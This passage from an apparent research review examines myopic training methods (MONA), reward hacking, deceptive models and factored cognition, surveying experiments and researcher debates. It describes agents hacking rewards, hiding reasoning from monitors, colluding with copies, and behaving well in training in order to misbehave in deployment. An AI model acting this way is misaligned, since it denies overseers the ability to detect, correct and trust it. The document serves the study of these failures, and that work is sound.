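Another environment gave inconclusive results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit for each auction and earned the difference between that limit and the price when it won. By design, each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions. In some versions, the agents could also message each other.

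With MONA, an agent learned from one auction at a time. As the researchers expected, it started low and bid up to its limit. They expected ordinary training over the whole series of auctions to produce collusion, with the agent that had the higher limit winning each time for about a penny. Agents trained this way did try to collude, sometimes by openly sharing their limits, and their rewards jumped when they did. But they never settled on colluding, and ended up bidding just as the MONA agents did.

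Ordinary training produced no lasting hack in the auction, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented one. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training set-up, in which two agents learned at once over long episodes. The result does show that agents don't always keep using a profitable hack after stumbling on it. We therefore can't estimate from the three successful environments how often MONA would make a difference in practice.

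### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that could already do the task properly. Real overseers don't have such a policy, so Heath replaced its approval with approval that a model had learned from examples.

Heath's paper first confirms that the data Farquhar and colleagues released from their PPO runs show the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA. By the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Because these figures come from the original runs, they are not an independent replication.

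For the new experiments, Heath trained two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely a move was to be part of intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of a hack. Approval was the first estimate minus the second. With the best version, the hacking rate was 0%, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The rest of the time, it presumably failed at the task.

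An agent that usually fails has few opportunities to hack, so the zero means very little. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath's longest run lasted 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that longer training might produce either a competent agent or a hacking one. The study also used only one type of gridworld.

MONA is attractive because the overseer doesn't have to recognise a hack, but Heath's second classifier learns from examples of hacking. Someone who can supply those examples could also use them to penalise the hack directly. A harder and more informative test would train the approval model only on judgements from people who don't know the hack exists.

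As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of MONA with a language model. The evidence on language models therefore comes from one team's results on two tasks, each with two steps.

### What the short horizon costs

The clearest drawback of myopic training is that it can lose good strategies whose point the overseer doesn't see, and the experiments don't measure this. In all three environments, the extra reward that MONA gave up came from hacking, so giving it up was an improvement. In the loan task, ignoring nationality lowered the reward from 1 to 0.4. If the overseer had mistakenly ruled out legitimate information that was just as predictive, the same loss of 0.6 would have brought no benefit.

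One reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post asked for tests on tasks that the researchers had not chosen for being hackable. Shah said the team had first tried more realistic tasks but had struggled to get any multi-step training to work on language models, with or without MONA. He expected this to be easier by 2025, but the core team had moved on to other work.

Lindner is fairly optimistic about how much capability would remain. He often reads a student's research proposal and recognises a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself. An agent that learned from such judgements could become better at research than the person judging it. He claims only that it could be good enough for tasks like automating alignment research, not that it would match the best possible result of outcome-based training.

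This depends on the agent being able to do better than its overseer, since otherwise the overseer could choose the actions itself. Farquhar and colleagues reply that true performance rose during training in both language-model environments, even though the overseer was a version of the same model. The loan result is stronger evidence than the programming result, because the programming learner started with instructions to write bad code and the overseer did not. Some of the learner's improvement may therefore have been a return to its normal ability.

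MONA also takes more of the overseer's time, because it needs a forecast for every step, while ordinary training can use one score at the end. A commenter on the post imagined training an agent on a trillion small computer actions of about ten tokens (short pieces of text) each. Three copies of a model would use 10,000 tokens to debate whether each action was a good idea, so judging would take a thousand times as many tokens as acting.

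Shah replied that an agent this weak wouldn't need a debate, and that each step could contain perhaps 100 such actions. With one debate of the same length per step, judging would take ten times as many tokens as acting, which is still a lot but no longer absurd. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. Without it, an agent booking a restaurant might sometimes open the menu by mistake, but the overseer would then approve of going back.

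MONA may also save some effort. In some experiments, Lindner's team found that agents trained with it explored more efficiently, because training could reinforce a good first step immediately and the agent would then practise from there. He still expected providing the approval to require the most resources.

Larger steps require fewer judgements and leave more room for good strategies, but also for hacks. Farquhar and colleagues think that weak agents could safely take long steps. For a strongly superhuman agent, a safe step might have to be very short, and nobody knows how short.

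Other ways to limit reward hacking also have drawbacks. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, but this distance isn't directly related to danger, so the penalty may block a harmless improvement and allow a harmful change. Another proposal, *quantilisation*, has an agent aim for a fairly good result, say at the 90th percentile, because the highest scores are the most likely to come from hacks. When Filan asked how this compares with MONA, Lindner said neither was clearly better and he would like to see experiments.

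### Advice for present systems and current practice

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA yet because they thought hacking was still easy enough to notice and fix before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended trying better monitoring first, but made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

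They also warned developers who don't use MONA that a model may learn to hide the reasoning a monitor looks for if they include the monitor's verdict in the reward and train over the full task. This warning applies even to systems that aren't superhuman, since the loan experiment used a small model from 2024.

The case for waiting was strongest while agents had short tasks and little freedom. Researchers have since worked hard on training agents over longer tasks, usually by improving how credit is assigned to earlier steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the lack of frequent reward as a fundamental bottleneck. An agent may take dozens of steps on a website and receive a single reward at the end, which gives little information about which steps mattered. The paper's method uses the outcome to estimate how much each step contributed, which is the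 kind of information that MONA keeps out of approval.

Step-level feedback is also common, but developers often add it to long-horizon training. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) lists outcome, process and single-turn rewards among the current options for agents that browse the web or write software. Any of these can be part of a long-horizon objective, so knowing that a developer uses process-based rewards isn't enough to tell whether their training is myopic.

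The way training combines step rewards can cause reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites research that identified summing the rewards as a main cause, and that greatly reduced hacking by using the lowest reward among the remaining steps instead. Suppose one solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and another has two steps that score 0.8 each. The sum favors the first solution, 2.0 to 1.6, despite its weak step, while the minimum favors the second, 0.8 to 0.2.

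Taking the minimum score across steps stops a model from making up for a bad step with several impressive ones. But it isn't myopic, because an early step still gets credit if it raises the lowest later score. In the programming environment, trivial tests could raise that score by letting bad code pass.

A commenter on the blog post asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah, who worked at one, declined to speculate in public but said that leading laboratories were far from having tried every good idea. He added that he saw too little serious hacking at the time to justify the loss of measured reward under MONA. Lindner said in 2025 that he most wanted a realistic demonstration, such as a coding agent that someone would want to build.

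## Does short-horizon training produce a system that does not plan ahead?

A short training horizon doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. *Myopic training* is a property of the training program, and anyone who can read the code can check for it. A trained model has *myopic cognition* if it doesn't choose outputs for their effects beyond the current step or episode. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, warn that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but isn't enough to ensure it, and that it is still unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

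### Training rules and trained models

Suppose a chess program gets a reward after each move equal to a strong engine's estimate of its chance of winning, and nothing later in the game affects that reward. This training is completely myopic, but the move with the highest estimate is usually the one that works out best ten moves later. A program that looks ten moves ahead will therefore score well, and training will reinforce whatever calculation lets it do so.

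Conversely, long-horizon training can produce a system that does not plan ahead. A delivery robot trained this way may learn only a table of which way to turn at each corner. The table works well because training credited early turns for later deliveries, but the robot does not predict anything when it looks up a turn.

Looking ahead is also different from having a long-term goal. The chess program might consider the next ten moves only to guess the engine's estimate, or it might have acquired the goal of winning. It would make the same moves in training either way. Its behavior would differ only when the move with the highest estimate was not the one most likely to win, for instance if a badly rated move gave the program a chance to crash its opponent's computer later. Safety depends mostly on the goal, which is harder to observe than the look-ahead.

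### Who has to see ahead

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder without a clear safety benefit. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary overseer can give it a reward of 0 at first and reward it later, when the reply shows how good the email was, but a myopic overseer has to judge the email immediately. Ngo pointed out that training AlphaGo this way would have required someone to understand the advantages of each of its moves, which he thought would have delayed it by years or decades.

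He also argued that the benefit is partly an illusion, because every approval function has an equivalent in ordinary reinforcement learning. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows, define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in s′).

A far-sighted agent trained on R has the same optimal policy as a myopic agent trained on M. For example, the delivery robot's overseer might give the three correct moves approval scores of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives rewards of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for the first move, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the second, and 1 for the last. These are the robot's original rewards, so the myopic robot and the ordinary robot have to learn the same policy, and any reasoning that helps one also helps the other.

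The equivalence shows that setting γ to 0 can't be what makes an agent safe, so any safety has to come from how the overseer arrives at M. It doesn't show that approval is dangerous. As a commenter replied, even a rule that scores actions at random corresponds to some reward, and nobody expects an agent that follows random scores to seek power.

Ngo doubted that overseers could safely judge an action by predicting its long-term consequences. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with each paragraph too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans to fill the novel with propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction contains the propaganda. If the propaganda persuades the overseer, the opening paragraph earns extra approval, and training reinforces the planning behind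 it.

An overseer who predicts less accurately is harder to manipulate but also less useful. Ngo compared persuasion with building a rocket, where the overseer would have to foresee which nuts and bolts the design will need months later. He thought engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does, so a forecast accurate enough to build the rocket would probably be accurate enough to include the propaganda. Xu and Hubinger discuss hiding the persuasive material from the overseer, but an overseer who disapproves of whatever they can't assess will restrict the agent to actions with simple, immediate benefits.

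Ngo accepted that ordinary and myopic training have different effects if an agent can tamper with its own reward. If tampering is possible at some point in an episode, an ordinary agent has reason to steer towards that point well in advance, while a myopic agent learns to tamper only when the opportunity is immediate. But he thought an agent was unlikely to discover such tampering by accident. An agent that tampers will probably already understand what it is doing and want to do it, and by then its goals will be largely set. Myopic training doesn't obviously prevent such goals from forming, since an agent may learn to plan far ahead to predict approval.

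### Small mistakes in approval

Rohin Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training probably doesn't lead to myopic cognition, especially in generally intelligent systems. He defended myopic training on different grounds, arguing that small errors in a reward can favour catastrophic plans, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing program that learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each action would not have approved the circling.

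A mistaken reward spreads further through an agent's behavior than a mistaken approval. If a designer accidentally gives a single state a reward of 100, an ordinary agent will look for routes to it from everywhere. When an overseer accidentally gives a single action an approval of 100, the agent takes that action if it comes up but has no reason to seek it out. The error would spread only if the overseer made a matching mistake about the step before, and the step before that.

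Ngo replied that overseers do make matching mistakes, because all their judgments come from the same process. An overseer who wrongly believes some outcome is wonderful will approve of every step towards it. If the agent's job is to collect berries, and the overseer approves of whatever they expect to lead to more berries, the agent will also earn approval for acquiring land and machinery. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove once the agent started trying to take over the world. Ngo thought that an overseer who could notice this could penalise it just as well through an ordinary reward.

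They eventually traced the disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, as long as the overseer is more capable than the agent, which amplification and debate are meant to achieve. If the agent is more capable, he agreed that the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences, and he didn't expect myopic training to help much in getting the agent to generalise correctly. His defence of myopic training therefore depends on amplification working, which makes it a good argument for combining the two but a poor one for using myopic training alone on systems that outperform their overseers.

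Hubinger also gave a reply that applies only to imitation. Imitative amplification rewards only closeness to the overseer's own answer, so an opening paragraph that prepares for propaganda earns no extra reward unless the overseer would have written it too. Ngo found this reasonable but didn't expect imitative amplification to compete with other methods.

He and Hubinger also had different goals. Hubinger cares much more about myopic cognition than about myopic training, because he sees it as a way to rule out deceptive models. He thought that a non-myopic training procedure might produce a myopic model. In the same discussion, a participant asked Hubinger what would make training favour a model that thinks "I'll match what HCH would do here, and HCH would pursue X" over one that thinks "I'll pursue X". The two give the same answers in training, so a training signal computed from the answers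 alone is the same for both.

### Short-sighted agents that cooperate with copies of themselves

Even a model that cares only about its current reward may act as if it were planning ahead. In Xu and Hubinger's example, an agent that presses a button earns 1 in the current episode, but the agent in the next episode loses 10. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now for a larger gain later, as a deceptive model does when it behaves well while its developers are watching. Xu and Hubinger therefore want an agent that always presses the button.

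An agent that cares only about the current episode seems certain to press. But it may notice that the agent in the previous episode was a near-copy of itself, facing the same choice and reasoning in the same way. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it has escaped the loss of 10. Let q be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice. The agent can then expect

press: 1 − 10q

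refrain: −10(1 − q)

and refraining looks better whenever q is above 0.55. This reasoning, known as *superrationality*, doesn't require the agent to care about the future at all. It treats its own choice as evidence about a choice that somebody like it has already made.

An agent's uncertainty about which step it is on can have the same effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 from every agent after the thousandth step. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step, it expects to lose more than 1 by pressing, so it refrains out of short-term self-interest alone. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use is in a similar position.

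In a stranger case, an agent can end the environment and get a reward of 1, or lose 1 so that its predecessor gains 10. The agent may suspect that it exists only inside its predecessor's prediction, and that the predecessor is using the prediction to decide whether to create it. If so, it may accept the loss to improve its chances of being created.

Myopia also doesn't determine an agent's goal. An agent whose short-term goal was not to press the button would be perfectly myopic and still behave exactly like a deceptive one. In fact, any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. Xu and Hubinger doubt that training would often produce such a perverse goal, but because it could, proving a model myopic would never be enough to prove it safe.

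### Hidden incentives in experiments

The experiment closest to the button came a year earlier, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The researchers were interested in recommendation systems, which can improve either by getting better at predicting what users will click on or by making users easier to predict. A myopic system shouldn't learn to change its users, because this helps only with later predictions. The researchers call an incentive to change users *hidden* when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

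They built a very small test in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0, training should teach an agent to defect.

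With a simple learning algorithm, agents almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly varying the copies' learning rates. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, and the rewards were the same, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more likely when the copying happened more often.

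One reason is that population-based training copies agents based on results that build up over many steps. Cooperation also appeared when the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over several steps, but not when the loop maximised reward over only one step. However, population-based training produced cooperation even when it copied agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that it also favours cooperation through a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward.

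They confirmed that correlation between successive moves can be enough to produce cooperation, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, its estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that mostly repeats its last move usually defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. This is roughly how Xu and Hubinger's superrational agent behaves, but the Q-learning agent does it without any reasoning.

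The agents in the population experiments can't have been planning, because their entire policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. The results therefore aren't evidence about myopic cognition in capable models, but they do show that setting γ = 0 inside the training loop doesn't guarantee that the whole process is myopic. Developers run an outer loop by hand whenever they train several versions of a model and keep the best. If someone building an amplified system kept the version of X that made the whole group perform best over a month, they would be selecting X for its effects on later answers, even if each training run was myopic.

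Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple training, although it still reached 20% in some cases with ten agents and copying at every step. The remedy didn't work well in their more realistic test, a simulated news service. Population-based training made the service's recommendations more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than simple training did at the same accuracy, so only the stronger systems exploited the incentive.

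A later commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* was fairly optimistic about current methods. They argued that crediting individual actions in reinforcement learning should teach reward-seeking agents to defect against their copies, if they train in similar enough situations, but that selecting among whole policies could teach them to collude. The commenter still worried about agents that are unsure where they are.

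### A decision theory that ignores other agents

If short-sighted agents cooperate with their copies because their reasoning is too sophisticated, one remedy is to simplify it. Xu and Hubinger propose looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against its copies, never wonder whether it is in a simulation, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent. *Causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what it causes, has most of these properties. An agent following it would press the button, since nothing it does can change its predecessor's choice. But the agent would also rewrite itself to follow another theory if that served its goals better.

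*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) modifies causal decision theory to deal with ordinary deception too. The L stands for "lonely". An agent using LCDT assumes that its decision has no influence on any other agent's decisions or on its own later ones. In a causal diagram, this means cutting the last arrow on every path from its decision to another decision. The agent still expects others to act, but it treats their actions as fixed in advance.

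In a simplified version of one of the post's tests, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each of three easy questions on which it matches a person's answer, and 10 for matching the person on a fourth. The person normally answers the fourth by tossing a coin, but copies the agent if it got the first three wrong. Answering the easy questions correctly gives an expected reward of 3 + 5 = 8, while deliberately failing them guarantees 10, so an agent that follows causal decision theory fails them. An LCDT agent believes that its early answers can't affect what the person does later, so it answers all three correctly.

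In another test, the agent can't tell whether it is in training or in use. If it misbehaves in training it gets 1 and the developers stop it. If it misbehaves in use it gets 4, and if it never misbehaves it gets 0. With one stage of each kind, an agent that behaves well with probability c at each stage expects

(1 − c) + 4c(1 − c),

which is highest at c = 3/8. So it pays to behave well some of the time in order to get past training. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer and thinks only about stages in use, where misbehaving pays. It therefore misbehaves everywhere, including in training, where the developers can catch it. The theory doesn't give the agent better goals, but it stops the agent from hiding them.

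LCDT greatly limits what an agent can do. An agent that thinks it can't influence people has no reason to ask someone to open a door. It is also indifferent between all answers that a person will rate, because it believes that none of them will change the rating, so LCDT is a bad fit for the human overseer's approval that MONA relies on. A commenter added that an agent that can't influence its own later decisions can't carry out multi-step plans. Relaxing the rule doesn't help much, because an agent that allows for its influence on even one later decision becomes deceptive in some of the tests.

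Its designers think the theory could still be useful for an agent that simulates HCH, since that agent has to work out what a tree of people would say, not affect them. But the guarantee depends on the agent correctly identifying which things are agents. If it models a person as a collection of cells, none of which makes decisions, it won't cut the causal links from its decision to that person, and the theory won't prevent it from deceiving them.

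### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of most alignment proposals, thinks a powerful myopic system is close to a contradiction, because a plan meant to work well in the future has to take that future into account. He made the objection in the comments on Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), using the example of designing a molecular machine that has to produce good effects over hours and days. In his view, the work itself is far-sighted even if the system doing it consists of myopic parts.

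Another commenter restated this as a kind of conservation law, saying that if a plan succeeds in bringing about specific distant consequences, something must have reasoned about them. Yudkowsky endorsed this version.

Hubinger accepted the law but said it did not rule out his proposal. His model would reason about distant consequences as much as it needed to, but its objective would concern only its own action. For example, it might aim to produce the answer closest to what HCH would say about the tram. It would have to predict how HCH would think about the next thirty years, but its objective would not depend on what happened in those years, so deceiving people to influence those events would not serve it.

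This moves the question to whatever the model imitates. dxu argued that if HCH would deceive people, a faithful imitation will too, and that an imitation too crude to reproduce the deception will probably be too crude to reproduce the competence. Hubinger agreed with the first point and said the answer was to imitate something that isn't deceptive. Imitation is still worthwhile because nobody can run HCH directly. But he conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough for the hardest tasks, which would require a more powerful target.

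Yudkowsky also objected that nobody will have a faithful imitation of a person in time, and that imperfect imitations become lethal when they do vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like the person it learned from isn't safe to amplify. He was describing the kind of model developers should aim for, and he thought the hardest part was getting training to produce it.

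By the end, the two sides disagreed more about what is likely than about what is possible. A critic argued that a model that understands how to achieve distant consequences will, by default, start pursuing distant goals of its own. Hubinger agreed, "by default but not by necessity". This is a large concession, because myopic training alone is the default case. If he is right, developers need some further method, such as the inspections he proposed for amplification, to get a model that understands long-term plans but has none of its own.

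### Looking ahead in language models

Language models offer a way to test part of this, since their basic training, predicting the next token, seems about as short-sighted as training can be. But a model can store intermediate results at one token and use them at later ones, and standard training adjusts the calculations at each token partly to reduce errors on later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for the information about later tokens that researchers find inside these models. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useless for the current token because it will help later. With *breadcrumbs*, the computation that is best for the current token also happens to be useful later.

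To separate the two, they trained some models in the ordinary way and others without the influence of later errors, so that each calculation was trained to improve only the current prediction. If pre-caching matters, these myopic models should do worse.

The first experiment used an artificial task that made pre-caching valuable. The model read a sequence of 64 numbers. At each position it usually had to repeat the current number, but with some probability it had to apply a complicated function to each of the ten previous numbers and add up the results. It could do this easily only if it had already computed the function as each number arrived. Ordinary models did so, and their errors were below 0.1. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering 0. Ordinary models computed the function in advance even when the sum was required only 1% of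 the time, so about 90% of the computed values were never used.

The difference was much smaller on real text. For GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, the average prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens scored 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that most of the useful information was breadcrumbs. The gap grew with model size among the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models started from ordinarily trained versions and saw only 64 tokens at a time, so it's hard to say how large the gap would be in a current model.

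Pre-caching is a weak form of planning. The training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can prepare for what is coming but can't reduce its errors by steering the text towards something easier. Wu and colleagues found that models look ahead when it helps, but because the text was fixed, their experiments couldn't have revealed a preference about the future.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a rhyme. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed the feature for the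 rhyme, it ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. Such interventions changed the last word only when the researchers made them at the line break.

The planned word also influenced how the model composed the rest of the line, so the model chose some words to set up a later one. Planning a rhyme isn't myopic cognition if a step is one token, but it is compatible with myopia if a step is a whole response, as it usually is when developers train chatbots on ratings. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the result as proof that such planning exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

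Even a purely short-sighted objective, such as predicting one token at a time, rewards looking ahead when the next token depends on later ones. A comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, apparently from one of the researchers, gives the example of asking a model what you call someone who studies the stars. Correctly starting the answer with "An" rather than "A" depends on "astronomer" coming next.

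How far ahead models look seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's internal calculations, before any output, contained about each later token. On a task based on a formal grammar, they contained some information about the next few tokens and steadily less about those further away. On a path-finding task, where the right first step depends on the whole route, they remained comparatively informative about distant tokens. This was true both of models trained to predict only the next token and of models trained to predict several at once. But a model can work out a whole route to choose the first step without having a preference about whether anyone reaches the end. None of these language-model experiments tested whether a model would accept a lower reward in one episode to gain more in another, the behaviour the button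 was designed to expose.

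## Can hard tasks be split among workers who see only a part?

Amplification depends on the *factored cognition* hypothesis, which holds that people can generally split hard questions into easier ones. Accounting departments and production lines already split some tasks, so the dispute is about how many tasks can be split and how small the pieces can get.

### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of the hypothesis is that a person coordinating several copies of a model does somewhat better than a single copy. The strong form is that enough workers can solve any task, however large, even if each has a fixed limit, such as ten minutes of work and a few hundred characters of reading.

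The pieces must also be self-contained. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, explain that a worker helping with a hard physics problem should be able to do their part without seeing the problem or even knowing that it is about physics. In most real teamwork, by contrast, everyone usually knows what the project is.

One round of the 2018 algorithm needs only the weak form, since Christiano and colleagues ask just that the copies help "at all". H can always match a single copy by passing the question on and repeating the reply, so H only has to find some way to improve on that.

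Unlimited improvement needs much more. If each round makes the model 10% better by some measure, it is more than ten times better after 25 rounds. But if the first round adds 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, the model never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start, even though the copies still help in every round and the weak form always holds. Each gain also has to be larger than what the model loses by learning imperfectly from the amplified system.

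If X only copies the amplified system, unlimited improvement requires the strong form. The model from round 50 learned from H working with the model from round 49, which learned from H working with the model from round 48, and so on back to an untrained model. Traced back through all the rounds, an answer consists only of small pieces of work by H, so more rounds won't help with a task that no arrangement of small pieces can solve.

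X can escape this limit if it knows things it didn't learn from H. Unlike the models in the 2018 experiments, a modern language model has learned a great deal from text before amplification begins. H can use that knowledge without being able to break it down. This makes amplification more capable, but some of the thinking no longer comes from steps a person took.

### Splitting reading questions and passing on code

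The non-profit research organisation Ought (2018) tested factored cognition on people because the language models of the time couldn't do open-ended reasoning. Late that year it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In six of them, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw one piece of the problem at a time and could answer it or split it further, usually within 90 seconds.

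A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought blamed the frantic pace for some of the difficulty and decided it would be better to limit how much text each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. It was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

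A second experiment ran from September to November 2018 and dropped the tree structure. It used programming puzzles from the website Project Euler, which need some mathematical insight as well as working code. The first player had ten minutes to write notes and code, then handed everything to a second player who had never seen the puzzle, and so on until somebody found the answer. Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 programmers volunteered, and that they started 40 puzzles and solved four.

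One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so many puzzles got no more time than a single player might have needed. The result shows that splitting the work this way was inefficient, but not that the other 36 puzzles were impossible to solve by relay.

The individual chains are more informative than the total. In the longest, 41 players worked on one puzzle and made substantial progress, but nobody found a mistake in a single line of code because the code had become too long to understand and debug in ten minutes. A former player recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Anyone who knows what a prime number is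 can write that test without knowing what it is for.

The relay tests what happens when people have too little time to use what they see. It doesn't test the strong form directly, since every player could see the whole puzzle and all the earlier work. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person on puzzles like these. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and thought players might improve as they learned how to divide the work.

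### Splitting the judging instead

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people split the task to having them split the evaluation of an answer. The new approach is closer to debate than to the 2018 algorithm. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, people don't need to rebuild that ability from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. And a judgment about which of two answers is better can serve directly as a training signal, even for a model that can't imitate a person exactly.

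In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who chose between the experts' answers in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review.

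Ought had hoped that people playing to win would develop good strategies, but the strategies they developed mostly depended on the rules of the game. The trees also became very large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought responded by having the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, and acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

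Ought then tried something simpler (Ought, 2020). Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about each, either clearly true or clearly false. They backed the claim with subclaims and backed each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Some judges saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Other judges saw one subclaim with its quotations. No judge saw the whole argument, and at least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

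Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, as intended. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Accuracy was 59% and 55% under two other rules it tried, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

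Ought also tested shorter arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, without subclaims. The best rule for these was right 65% of the time, which is too close to 69% to show that the extra level helped. This is probably the most important gap in the experiment, because the strong form predicts that further splitting will let people judge harder claims.

The mistakes show why small pieces can mislead. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", which he meant as an insult to immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review, such as one character having finished college, made this clear, but no short quotation did. In another review, a paragraph about a woman's bad week conveyed that the film was good, though no single sentence did.

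Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of nine false claims that the method accepted under one of the looser rules. Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well as quote, making each step simpler, and building larger trees, but it hadn't tested any of these changes. It concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle, even when the arguments have only a few steps.

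### Summarising a book from its parts

Ought had also begun to test whether models could learn to split questions. It trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to break up questions such as how many cells a certain tiny frog has. A good way to split that question is to ask for the volumes of the frog and of a cell, then divide the first by the second. The model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. On another set of questions, a system that split each question and searched the web for answers to the parts got about 30% right.

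OpenAI ran a much larger test two years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were far too long for the model to read at once. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined neighbouring summaries into new passages for the model to summarise, and this was repeated until one summary of the book was left. The same model wrote the summaries at every level. To help it follow the story, it was also shown summaries of what came just before.

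The researchers first trained the model to imitate human-written summaries of single passages, then used people's comparisons between pairs of its summaries for reward modelling. Training began with passages of the original text and moved up to passages made of the model's own summaries. The people giving feedback therefore didn't need to read the book, only the short text the model had been given.

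The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. People who had read each book rated the summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5. The model's summaries usually got many important events right but listed them without showing much of how they were connected.

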